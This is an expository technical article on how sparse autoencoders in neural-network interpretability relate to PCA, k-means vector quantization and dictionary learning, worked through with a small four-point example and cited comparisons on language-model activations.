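# How sparse autoencoders relate to dictionary learning, vector quantization and PCA

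## The shared problem: rebuilding data from a dictionary and a code

Principal component analysis (PCA), vector quantization, dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders each find a list of building blocks for a collection of vectors and approximate every vector as a weighted sum of those blocks. PCA goes back to Karl Pearson in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in 1933. Engineers developed vector quantization to compress signals, and dictionary learning grew out of work in the 1990s on natural images and the visual cortex. Sparse autoencoders became a standard tool around 2023 in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers use them to split a network's internal numbers into parts that a person can understand.

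All four methods rebuild the data with the same weighted sum. They differ in which weights they allow and how they compute them.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. For each input, such as one word of a text, a layer produces a vector of n numbers called its activation, x. In many layers, each number is the output of one artificial neuron, so the obvious way to understand an activation is to find out what each neuron responds to.

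Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In a small language model studied in the same paper, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an observer can learn very little from a high value on it.

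One proposed explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) works out in detail. Features are the properties that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". Under this hypothesis, there are more features than the n dimensions of the activation space, but only a few are active on any one input. Each feature has its own direction in that space, and an activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

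This is possible because the directions need not be exactly perpendicular. An n-dimensional space holds at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. However, reading off one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This interference causes little error overall if features are rarely active together.

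*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how two features can share a single number if they are rarely active. The features are independent, each equal to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise, and the number stored is the first minus the second. A positive difference means that the first feature is active, and a negative difference means that the second is. Applying ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to the difference gives the first feature, and applying it to the negative of the difference gives the second. This readout fails only when both features are active and cancel out, which happens with probability p². It recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 95% at p = 0.05. The best linear readout recovers exactly half, however rare the features are.

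With three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, a similar readout is exact when only one feature is active. But if all three are active with equal strength, their directions sum to zero, and no method can distinguish that activation from one with no active features.

Small networks, at least, do learn such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three, much as PCA would. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

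For large trained networks the evidence is less direct. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested the additive part of the hypothesis on an image network. They added the network's activation for a picture of an elephant to its activation for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum came close to the activation for a picture showing both. Across ten examples the match was significantly better than a baseline (p < 10⁻⁵), while the match from adding raw pixels was not significantly better (p ≈ 0.88). The sample is small, and additivity alone does not show that features outnumber dimensions.

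Polysemantic neurons don't show superposition either. As Shi and colleagues point out, if two features have perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, although nothing is in superposition. Bricken and colleagues found another way polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Suppose four features are mutually exclusive, each predicts a different next word, and the network has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7, so training favors the polysemantic neuron.

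Not every feature clearly fits the one-direction format, either. Shi and colleagues cite work on language models in which days of the week and months lie on circles in two-dimensional planes, though researchers dispute whether such a circle is a single feature. The word "feature" also lacks a settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three and tentatively favored "a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron".

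If the hypothesis is right, though, PCA finds too few directions to give each feature its own. It finds at most n, so a method that can find more is needed.

### Dictionary, code and explained variance

The list of building blocks is the dictionary, an n-by-m matrix D. Its m columns d₁, …, d_m are the atoms, each a vector of the same length as an activation. The code z is a vector of m coefficients that say how much of each atom to use. With a constant offset b, the approximation is

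x ≈ x̂ = Dz + b = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m.

Bricken and colleagues use the same formula and note that it is an ordinary matrix factorization, long familiar from dictionary learning. Like much of the literature, they call the atoms' directions "features". It is safer to keep the two terms separate, because atoms are what a method has learned, and whether they match the features that the network supposedly represents is an empirical question.

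A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms than dimensions, so that m is greater than n. Bricken and colleagues worked with a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms, the largest of them 256 times overcomplete. A code is sparse if most of its entries are zero, and k stands for the number of non-zero entries that a method allows. (The k in "k-means", the usual algorithm for vector quantization, is a different number. It counts clusters, which correspond to atoms and therefore to m.)

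Doubling an atom and halving its coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so many methods fix the length of every atom at 1. The offset is a convenience, since it acts like one more atom whose coefficient is always 1.

The encoder maps an activation to its code, and the decoder maps the code back to an approximate activation. Together they form an autoencoder, a system whose target output is its input. The decoder is z ↦ Dz + b in all four methods, but the encoders have much less in common. PCA uses a linear map, while classical dictionary learning searches for a code for each input.

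To measure how good a reconstruction is, compare its squared error with the spread of the data around their mean x̄:

unexplained variance = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖².

Explained variance is one minus this. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a method that always returns the mean scores 0. Shi and colleagues got the 95% above by applying the same formula to the values of individual features. They could do this in a toy model because its builder chose the features. In a trained network, nobody knows the true feature values, so researchers can compute explained variance only for the activations.

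Four points in the plane are enough to compare the methods by hand:

(2, 0), (4, 0), (0, 1), (0, 3).

The four points can be treated as activations of a layer with n = 2. One feature lies along the horizontal axis and takes the values 2, 4, 0 and 0. The other lies along the vertical axis and takes the values 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the two are never active together. The example has only as many features as dimensions, so it has sparsity without superposition, which keeps the arithmetic easy.

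The mean of the points is (1.5, 1). Their squared distances from it are 1.25, 7.25, 2.25 and 6.25, which add up to 17. This total squared deviation is the baseline for judging any reconstruction. Suppose the dictionary holds the single atom (1, 0), the offset is zero, and the code is the point's first coordinate. This reconstructs the first two points exactly and the other two as (0, 0), with squared errors of 1 and 9. Unexplained variance is 10/17, or about 59%, even though the atom matches one of the two features perfectly. PCA finds a single atom with a much lower error, but that atom matches neither feature.

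### One objective, four restrictions

All four methods choose the dictionary, the offset and the codes so as to

minimize Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − (Dzᵢ + b)‖², subject to a restriction on the codes zᵢ.

The restriction is necessary because a dictionary with n or more atoms could otherwise solve the problem trivially. If n of the atoms are the coordinate axes, copying each activation into its code gives zero error, but we learn nothing about the data from it.

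| Method | Atoms | Codes allowed | How the method finds a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | few (m less than n) | any z | linear projection |
| Vector quantization | any number | one entry equal to 1, the rest 0 | nearest atom |
| Dictionary learning | m may exceed n | at most k non-zero entries | a search for each x |
| Sparse autoencoder | m may exceed n | at most k non-zero entries | one layer applied to x |

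The last two rows follow *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026), which treats the sparse autoencoder as an estimator for the dictionary learning problem. Both rows have a common variant that replaces the hard limit on the code with a penalty. It adds a multiple of the sum of the absolute values of z to the squared error and lets the number of non-zero entries vary from input to input. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders this way.

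The table is enough to rank some of the methods by reconstruction error, without any data. If all the methods have the same number of atoms, m, and m is below n, none can have a lower error than PCA, because PCA allows every code. Dictionary learning allows only sparse codes. Vector quantization allows only the sparse codes with a single non-zero entry equal to 1, and the sparse autoencoder allows only those that one layer can compute, so neither of these two methods can have a lower error than dictionary learning. The order changes if the methods instead have the same number of active atoms, k. PCA with k atoms cannot beat the best choice of k atoms from a larger dictionary, because the larger dictionary could include PCA's atoms. A claim that one method "reconstructs better" than another therefore means little unless it says whether the methods had the same total number of atoms or the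 same number of active ones.

The shared objective can be minimized by alternating between two steps. The first step fixes the codes and finds the best dictionary and offset, which is an ordinary least-squares problem. The second fixes the dictionary and offset and finds the best code for each input, which is a separate small problem for each one. Neither step increases the error, but the procedure can get stuck at a solution that is not the best one. PCA avoids this problem because a standard matrix decomposition solves it exactly. Finding the exact optimum for vector quantization is NP-hard, meaning no efficient general algorithm is known and most computer scientists expect none.

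Earlier papers have already unified these methods. Roweis and Ghahramani (1999), in *A Unifying Review of Linear Gaussian Models*, started from a single model in which a hidden code is multiplied by a matrix and Gaussian noise is added. If the code is itself Gaussian, shrinking the noise to zero gives PCA. If a winner-take-all rule first sets the code's largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0, the same limit gives vector quantization. Udell, Horn and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Low Rank Models*, dropped the probabilities and used one objective with a penalty on the code. Making the penalty zero for permitted codes and infinite for all others can give k-means or impose a sparsity limit, while penalizing absolute values gives dictionary learning. They trace this kind of unified view back to a 2001 paper by Collins, Dasgupta and Schapire. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic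 Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, applied the idea to interpretability and included sparse autoencoders. *SplInterp* (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with k-means and with separate PCAs fitted to different regions of the data.

Fel and colleagues also compared some of the methods on the last layer of three image classifiers, using ten classes of images. They tested PCA, k-means and non-negative matrix factorization, which allows no negative entries in the dictionary or the code. On the classifier ResNet50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for non-negative factorization and 0.66 for k-means. The share of zeros in the codes rose in the same order, from 0% to 44% to 95%. The other two classifiers gave the same order on both measures, as one would expect from the restrictions each method imposes.

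The stability test by Fel and colleagues is more interesting, because its result does not follow from the objective. They refitted each method on different subsets of the images and measured how much the atoms changed. PCA, which had the best reconstruction, had the least consistent atoms. On ResNet50 it scored 0.38, compared with 0.14 for non-negative factorization and 0.08 for k-means, where lower means more consistent. They did not include the sparse autoencoder in these measurements.

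## Principal component analysis as a linear autoencoder

Textbooks usually present PCA as a search for the directions in which data vary most. An autoencoder with a linear encoder and decoder, trained to minimize squared error, learns the same subspace as PCA, but its atoms are much less constrained than the principal components. This difference matters for interpretability because researchers hope to read the atoms as features.

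### Why the best linear autoencoder performs PCA

Let the encoder be a matrix E with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n. The reconstruction is x̂ = DEx + b. Whatever D and E are, the best offset is b = x̄ − DEx̄, which makes the average error zero. Putting this back in gives

x̂ − x̄ = DE(x − x̄),

so the offset has the same effect as subtracting the mean from the data beforehand. From here on, x is an activation with the mean already subtracted, and x̂ = DEx.

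For any code z, the reconstruction Dz lies in the subspace spanned by the m atoms. The closest point to x in that subspace is its orthogonal projection, and the linear encoder E = (DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ gives a code that decodes to exactly that point. A nonlinear encoder therefore cannot reduce the reconstruction error further. Bourlard and Kamp (1988) made this point in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*, when some researchers saw nonlinear networks of this kind as promising tools for data compression. The argument fails when codes must be sparse, because the projection then usually requires a code that the method doesn't allow.

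It remains to find the best subspace. Projection splits x into two perpendicular parts, the part that the subspace captures and the error, and by Pythagoras their squared lengths add up to that of x. Minimizing the error is therefore the same as maximizing what the subspace captures. Let S = Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, which is the covariance matrix times the number of data points. It has perpendicular eigenvectors u₁, …, u_n of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_n, and λⱼ is the data's total squared deviation along uⱼ. A subspace captures

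λ₁w₁ + λ₂w₂ + … + λ_n w_n,

where wⱼ is the squared length of the projection of uⱼ onto the subspace. Each wⱼ lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to m. The sum is largest when the m largest eigenvalues have weight 1 and the others have weight 0. The best subspace is therefore the span of u₁, …, u_m, the first m principal components, and the remaining error is λ_{m+1} + … + λ_n.

Gradient training can find this solution. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that the error has no local minima other than the best one. Any set of m eigenvectors gives a point where the gradient of the error is zero, but every set except the best one gives a saddle point, from which some small change lowers the error.

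For the four points (2, 0), (4, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3), subtracting the mean (1.5, 1) gives (0.5, −1), (2.5, −1), (−1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 2). The matrix S has 11 and 6 on its diagonal and −6 in both off-diagonal entries. Its eigenvalues are 15 and 2, which add up to the total squared deviation of 17. The first axis is (3, −2)/√13 and the second is (2, 3)/√13. With only the first axis, the squared errors are 4/13, 4/13, 9/13 and 9/13. They add up to 2, so 2/17 of the variance, or about 12%, is unexplained. The atom (1, 0) with no offset left 59% unexplained. Using only the second axis gives an error of 15, and this solution is the saddle point in this example.

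The coefficient of PCA's atom rises with the first feature and falls with the second. On these four points, its sign shows which feature is active and its size shows how strongly, so a nonlinear readout could recover both features exactly, though a linear decoder with one atom cannot.

### The error fixes only the subspace

For any invertible m-by-m matrix A,

DE = (DA)(A⁻¹E).

Replacing the dictionary D by DA and the encoder E by A⁻¹E changes every atom but no reconstruction. Baldi and Hornik expected the matrix A that training produces to look "random". They thought this was the main reason earlier simulations hadn't revealed the link with PCA. The hidden units of the trained networks seemed to contribute evenly instead of forming a first component, a second one and so on.

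With two atoms, any pair that isn't parallel reconstructs the four points perfectly, so the error can't be used to tell which pair matches the features. It is zero for PCA's two axes and also for the horizontal and vertical axes, which do match them.

PCA narrows the choice of atoms with two further requirements. The atoms must be perpendicular and of length 1, and their coefficients must be uncorrelated over the data. If the eigenvalues are distinct, only the eigenvectors satisfy both, up to sign. If we sort them by variance, the first atom is the best single one, the first two span the best plane, and so on. This does not lower the error at a given m, but amounts to also requiring the lowest error at every smaller m.

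Even then, axes with equal eigenvalues are not uniquely determined. If two eigenvalues are close, a slightly different sample can rotate both axes a long way within the plane they span. This may partly explain why PCA had the least consistent atoms when Fel and colleagues refitted their methods to different subsets of images.

Ordinary training practice can remove some of the ambiguity. In *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (2018), Plaut reported that one could read the principal axes off a trained linear autoencoder. This was surprising, because the plain squared error treats all choices of A alike. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, looked at the code and found that the training had included the common penalty on squared weights. Plaut's theorem was wrong as stated, and Plaut retracted it,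 but Kunin and colleagues proved a corrected version. Suppose that training minimizes

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − DExᵢ‖² + c(‖D‖² + ‖E‖²),

where the last two terms add up the squares of all entries in D and E. The encoder then becomes the transpose of the decoder, and the only freedom left is to rotate or reflect the code. Stretching an atom and shrinking its encoder weights to match no longer costs nothing, but a rotation preserves all lengths and so leaves the penalty unchanged. The atoms themselves can still be mixtures of the principal axes. A singular value decomposition of D, a standard matrix factorization, then recovers the axes.

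The penalty also shrinks the reconstruction along axis j, multiplying it by 1 − c/λⱼ, and removes axes whose eigenvalue is below c. For the four points with two atoms, c = 1 keeps 14/15 of the first component and half of the second, while c = 3 removes the second.

Unequal penalties make the extra decomposition unnecessary. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) gives each atom a different penalty, all smaller than the smallest eigenvalue to be kept. At the optimum, the atom with the smallest penalty lies along the axis with the most variance, the next along the second axis, and so on. Gradient descent finds the right subspace quickly but then turns the atoms toward the axes very slowly, and more slowly the more atoms there are. The loss barely changes during this second phase, so training would look finished before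 the atoms had aligned. According to *PCAE* (2026), such schemes recover PCA exactly in linear autoencoders but do not extend to nonlinear ones.

### Which features PCA can recover

Suppose that each activation is a sum of features, with feature j contributing its strength sⱼ times a direction fⱼ of length 1. PCA's atoms match the feature directions if the directions are perpendicular and the strengths are uncorrelated and all have different variances. The directions fⱼ are then eigenvectors of S. There can be at most n such features.

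The four points fail the second condition. Their two features have perpendicular directions and different variances, but the strengths are negatively correlated because the features are never active together. The same is true of any two features whose strengths are never negative and that are never active together, because whenever one is active, the other is zero and therefore below its average.

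The result depends on the offset. If we fix it at zero and don't subtract the mean, the matrix for the four points has 20 and 10 on its diagonal and 0 off it, and PCA returns the horizontal and vertical axes, which are exactly the features. But its error with one atom is then 10 instead of 2, so the version with the better atoms has the worse reconstruction. Dropping the offset isn't a general remedy either, because it mixes independent features, which the usual version handles correctly. To choose between the versions, we would have to know how the features occur together.

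The condition on variances fails for some of the simplest cases of superposition. One example is three independent features in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other and with equal variances. Their contributions to S add up to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the data vary equally in every direction and PCA has no unique axes. The same is true of the pentagon of five features that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy network, if the features have equal variances. With unequal variances, PCA gives two specific perpendicular axes, but there are still more features than axes.

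All these failures occur because PCA uses only the variances and covariances of the data, which can be the same for many different sets of features. Independent component analysis also uses other aspects of the distribution, and sparse methods assume that most features are inactive on any one input.

### Sparse axes and sparse codes

Sparse PCA limits how many of the original coordinates each axis may involve. Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis (2015), in *Optimal Sparse Linear Auto-Encoders and Sparse PCA*, give the example of biological data in which each coordinate is a gene. An axis that involves five genes is easier to explain than one that involves thousands. Every data point may still have a non-zero coefficient on every axis, whereas a sparse autoencoder represents each data point with only a few non-zero coefficients.

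Dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders both use sparse coding, which limits how many atoms each data point may use but allows each atom to involve every coordinate. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) give the usual motivation in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, which is that a single sentence contains only a few of the concepts that a whole collection of texts covers.

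The four points don't show this distinction because their features lie along the coordinate axes, which makes both the atoms and the codes sparse. If we rotate the points by 45 degrees, a dictionary with the atoms (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2 still gives each point a code with one non-zero entry. Sparse PCA with one non-zero coordinate per axis would have to return the coordinate axes, each of which now responds to both features. In a neural network the coordinates are often neurons, many of them polysemantic, so requiring sparse axes would be the wrong restriction.

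Sparse axes also make the problem harder. The usual version, finding the sparse axis with the most variance, is NP-hard. Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis found an efficient algorithm that guarantees an error at most 1 + ε times that of PCA with m axes. It uses on the order of m/ε non-zero entries per axis, which is also the order required for that guarantee.

### PCA and a sparse autoencoder on the same activations

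Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, compared PCA with sparse autoencoders on ten language models, including GPT-2 and members of the Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The comparison can show where the lower error of sparse codes comes from. They generally took activations from the middle layer. Their autoencoders used the TopK rule, which keeps the 64 largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero. Each dictionary had four times as many atoms as the activations had dimensions, so GPT-2's had 3,072 atoms for 768 dimensions. They trained the autoencoders for 20,000 steps on five million activations from Wikipedia text.

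For nine of the models, they measured the error outside the first principal component, for reasons that will become clear below. The first baseline, fixed PCA, used the next 64 components for every input. The second allowed PCA to choose, for each input, the 64 components with the largest coefficients. Five of the nine models give the range of unexplained variance:

| Model | PCA, fixed 64 | PCA, 64 chosen per input | TopK autoencoder |
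|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.545 | 0.362 | 0.141 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.336 | 0.211 | 0.116 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.745 | 0.639 | 0.282 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.595 | 0.472 | 0.316 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.522 | 0.435 | 0.210 |

The middle column keeps PCA's perpendicular atoms and changes only the rule for using them, so the drop from the first column to the second is the gain from choosing atoms separately for each input. Because the atoms are perpendicular, the squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients left out, so keeping the 64 largest gives the best possible sparse code for that dictionary. The drop from the second column to the third comes from using a different dictionary.

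In GPT-2, choosing which PCA axes to use for each input accounts for about 45% of the total improvement, and the new dictionary accounts for the other 55%. Across the nine models, the share from choosing axes per input ranges from 23% in Pythia-6.9B to 57% in Pythia-70M. PCA's own axes can therefore provide a good part of the apparent benefit of learned atoms, but in most of the models they provide less than half.

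The second step still combines two changes, since the autoencoder has more atoms than PCA and also fits them for sparse use. A separate experiment on GPT-2 suggests that the number of atoms isn't the main factor. The unexplained variance outside the first component rose from 0.149 to 0.176 with half as many atoms and fell to 0.131 with twice as many. But even the half-sized dictionary has twice as many atoms as dimensions, so the experiment doesn't show what a learned dictionary of PCA's size would do.

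Two details of the comparison favor PCA. The autoencoder had to represent the first component with the same 64 coefficients it used for everything else, while the PCA baselines could use all of theirs for the other components. The autoencoder's one-layer encoder also doesn't necessarily find the best code for its dictionary, whereas the second baseline does.

On the other hand, counting only coefficients understates the size of a sparse code, which also has to record which atoms are active. Specifying 64 of 3,072 atoms takes about 444 bits. Specifying 64 of GPT-2's remaining 767 principal components takes about 313 bits, and fixed PCA needs none because it always uses the same components. If we store each coefficient in 8 bits, the 64 values take 512 bits, so recording the choice of atoms nearly doubles the size of the autoencoder's code. Fixed PCA could use about 120 components in the same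 storage. Comparing equal numbers of coefficients is therefore reasonable if the aim is to have few active parts for a person to read, but it doesn't show that sparse codes compress activations more efficiently.

### When one component dominates

The first component is left out because it accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied. This share is so large because of massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates on certain tokens, often the first one in a text. PCA is most reliable at finding a direction with far more variance than the rest, and this direction matters to the network. When Delisle and Tan replaced GPT-2's coefficient on it with the average value, the model's prediction loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73. Doing the same to random directions raised it only to 3.94. Using a separate average for each token position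 brought the loss back to 3.93, so most of what the network uses from the component depends on the token's position.

Explained variance is close to useless when one direction is this large. Let w be the first component's share of the variance. If an autoencoder reconstructs that component almost perfectly, then

unexplained variance overall ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained variance outside the first component.

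The share of total variance explained can make a reconstruction look nearly perfect even when it misses much of the variance outside the first component. On held-out text, the GPT-2 autoencoders left 0.4% of the total variance unexplained, but 14% of the variance outside the first component. For Qwen-2.5-7B, where the first component accounts for 99.9% of the variance, the corresponding figures were 0.04% and 33%.

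The dominant component also reintroduces a form of the linear autoencoder's ambiguity. Suppose the signal to reconstruct is av, where a is a positive number and v is a fixed direction. One atom along v can reconstruct it, but so can infinitely many pairs of atoms tilted away from v by an angle θ in opposite directions. Each atom in a pair has the coefficient a/(2 cos θ), and their components perpendicular to v cancel. TopK limits the number of active atoms but not the size of their coefficients, so neither the single atom nor a pair has an advantage as long as the limit allows two atoms.

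Different training runs settle on different solutions. Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders per model from different random seeds and counted an atom as shared if another run had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They then ranked atoms by how much the language model's loss rose when they removed each one. In GPT-2, 47% of all atoms were shared, but only 5.5% of the 50 most important ones were. The unstable atoms are mostly those that jointly rebuild the first component. They make up about 1% of the active dictionary, and they look important largely because their parts outside the first component cancel each other, and removing one atom upsets that cancellation. In four of the models, removing only an atom's part outside the first component caused 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the whole atom. In the two Gemma models, where the first component has 70% and 78%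 of the variance, about 90% of the top atoms were shared.

A penalty on the size of the coefficients should favor the single atom, because the leaning pair's coefficients add up to a/cos θ, which is larger than a. With such a penalty, the share of GPT-2's top 50 atoms that recurred across runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. Contrary to what the argument suggests, the number of partly aligned atoms also rose, from 65 to about 1,300 per run. They still filled most of the top 50, but different runs now found largely the same ones.

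The other remedy is to leave the first component to PCA, which handles it well. Delisle and Tan subtracted that component, trained the autoencoder on the remainder, and added it back to the reconstruction. In the models with the problem, sharing among the top 50 atoms rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside the first component fell by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5% in the other models.

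Sharing across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so the repair mainly changes which atoms reach the top of the ranking. Agreement between runs also doesn't show that the atoms match the network's features. PCA always returns the same axes for the same data, but for the four points it returns a mixture of two features.

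## Vector quantization as a code with one active entry

Vector quantization replaces each activation with the closest atom, so one entry of its code is 1 and all the others are 0. It can have far more atoms than the activations have dimensions, but with m atoms it can produce only m different reconstructions.

The offset b is unnecessary here, because adding it to every atom has the same effect. The problem is then to

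minimize Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − dⱼ‖².

### The k-means algorithm

The usual method is k-means, and the usual word for its atoms is centroids. Stuart Lloyd devised the standard version at Bell Labs in 1957, for converting analog signals to digital ones. It starts from some initial centroids and alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each point to its nearest centroid.
2. Move each centroid to the mean of its points.

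These are the code and dictionary steps for minimizing the shared objective. Neither step raises the error, and there are only finitely many ways to divide the points among the centroids, so the algorithm eventually stops.

Take the four points (2, 0), (4, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3), and start with centroids at (2, 0) and (0, 1). The point (4, 0) is closer to the first centroid and (0, 3) to the second, so the centroids move to (3, 0) and (0, 2), and another round leaves them there. Every point is now at distance 1 from its centroid, so the total squared error is 4 and the unexplained fraction of the variance is 4/17, or about 24%.

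A different start can give a worse result. If the centroids start at (2, 0) and (4, 0), both points on the vertical axis are closer to (2, 0), so that centroid moves to the mean of three points, (2/3, 4/3). The point (2, 0) is then at a squared distance of 32/9 from this centroid and 4 from the other, so it stays in the same cluster. The algorithm stops with an error of 22/3, almost twice the best possible. People therefore usually run k-means from several starts and keep the best result.

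Even the best error of 4 is higher than PCA's error of 2 with a single atom. In this example, the line through the two centroids is PCA's first axis. PCA records where along that line each point falls, while k-means records only which centroid is closer. In general, m centroids lie in a flat space of at most m − 1 dimensions, so k-means with m centroids can't have a lower error than PCA with m − 1 atoms. It can do better than PCA only by using more atoms. However, each centroid in this example lies along one of the two features, while PCA's atom lies along neither.

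### The nearest centroid from a linear layer

Finding the nearest centroid sounds quite different from what a neural network layer does, but the two are closely related. For a centroid c,

‖x − c‖² = ‖x‖² − 2c·x + ‖c‖².

The first term is the same for every centroid, so the nearest one is the one with the largest value of

c·x − ½‖c‖².

This is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, which a linear layer can compute. The k-means encoder is therefore a linear layer with the centroids as weights and −½‖c‖² as biases, followed by a hard choice that sets the largest output to 1 and the rest to 0. For the centroids (3, 0) and (0, 2), the biases are −4.5 and −2:

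| Point | Score for (3, 0) | Score for (0, 2) | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1.5 | −2 | (3, 0) |
| (4, 0) | 7.5 | −2 | (3, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −4.5 | 0 | (0, 2) |
| (0, 3) | −4.5 | 4 | (0, 2) |

The biases prevent long centroids from winning just because they are long. For example, the point (1, 1) is closer to (0, 2) than to the other centroid. With the biases, the other centroid scores −1.5 and (0, 2) scores 0, so (0, 2) wins. Without them, the scores would be 3 and 2, and the wrong centroid would win.

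*SplInterp* derives the same formula for the biases. A TopK autoencoder can learn other biases, which shift the boundaries between regions and turn the partition into a power diagram. With the k-means biases, one layer always finds the best code, so a separate search for each input would not improve it. This is not generally true when a code can have several active entries.

### Letting the coefficient vary

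K-means gives (2, 0) and (4, 0) the same code, so it loses the strength of the feature. We can keep the strength by letting the single non-zero entry take any value. Engineers call this gain-shape vector quantization, where the gain is the size of that entry and the shape is the direction of the atom.

For an atom d of length 1 and a coefficient a, the squared error is ‖x‖² − 2a(d·x) + a². The best coefficient is a = d·x, which leaves an error of ‖x‖² − (d·x)². The best atom is therefore the one with the largest absolute value of d·x. Doubling x doubles every d·x and doesn't change which atom is best, so the method clusters data by direction, regardless of length.

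The atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) match the features exactly. With these atoms, the four points get the coefficients 2, 4, 1 and 3, and the error is 0. K-means would need four centroids, one per point, to reach zero error.

*K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) introduces a dictionary learning algorithm of the same name and gives its exact relation to vector quantization. When each point may use only one atom, the algorithm is identical to k-means if the coefficient must be 1, and performs gain-shape quantization if the coefficient is free. In the dictionary update, the best atom for a group of points is their mean if the coefficient is fixed at 1. If it is free, the best atom is the direction that best fits the group, which is the group's first principal axis computed without subtracting the mean.

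A TopK autoencoder with k = 1 is a form of gain-shape quantization rather than k-means, because its coefficient varies. It finds the best code if its encoder weights equal its atoms, the atoms all have length 1, and its biases are zero. However, TopK keeps the largest entry, not the one with the largest absolute value, so the autoencoder needs separate atoms for a direction and its opposite.

The best such autoencoder should have an error no higher than k-means with the same number of atoms. Starting from any k-means solution, we can keep each centroid's direction and adjust the coefficient for each point. Leaving the coefficients unchanged gives the k-means reconstruction, so the best adjustment can't increase the error. If a trained autoencoder does worse than k-means, the cause is its training or its encoder, not the restriction on its codes.

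Both methods reconstruct a point poorly when two features are active together. For the point (2, 3), the best single atom from the dictionary above is (0, 1), which leaves a squared error of 4. A code with two active entries reconstructs the point exactly.

### Several active entries

A code with one active entry needs a separate entry for each combination of features, so its codebook grows quickly when features combine freely. Suppose each activation is the sum of one of 10 language directions and one of 100 topic directions. K-means needs 1,000 centroids to represent every combination, while a code with two active entries needs only 110 atoms.

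There are m!/(k!(m − k)!) ways to choose k atoms from m. A dictionary of 1,000 atoms can therefore divide the activation space into 1,000 regions at k = 1, 499,500 at k = 2 and over 166 million at k = 3. But the reconstructions in these regions are not independent of each other. Four atoms with coefficients of 1 have six pairwise sums, and these satisfy

(d₁ + d₂) + (d₃ + d₄) = (d₁ + d₃) + (d₂ + d₄),

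so any three of the sums in this equation determine the fourth. K-means with six centroids can put them anywhere. The extra regions are useful only if the data combine in the same additive way.

A TopK autoencoder with few atoms and a low k falls between clustering and dictionary learning. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses one to sort sentences from language models' reasoning into types. The number of atoms sets the maximum number of types, and k sets how many can occur in one sentence.

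Binary sparse codes allow several active entries but set each active coefficient to 1, so the reconstruction is a sum of codewords. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tested them in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* because many atoms of ordinary sparse autoencoders are easy to interpret only when their coefficients are high. One atom in their experiments responded to documentation in Python code at high values and to a wide mixture of text at low ones. If coefficients can only be 0 or 1, such a mixture can't be confined to low values.

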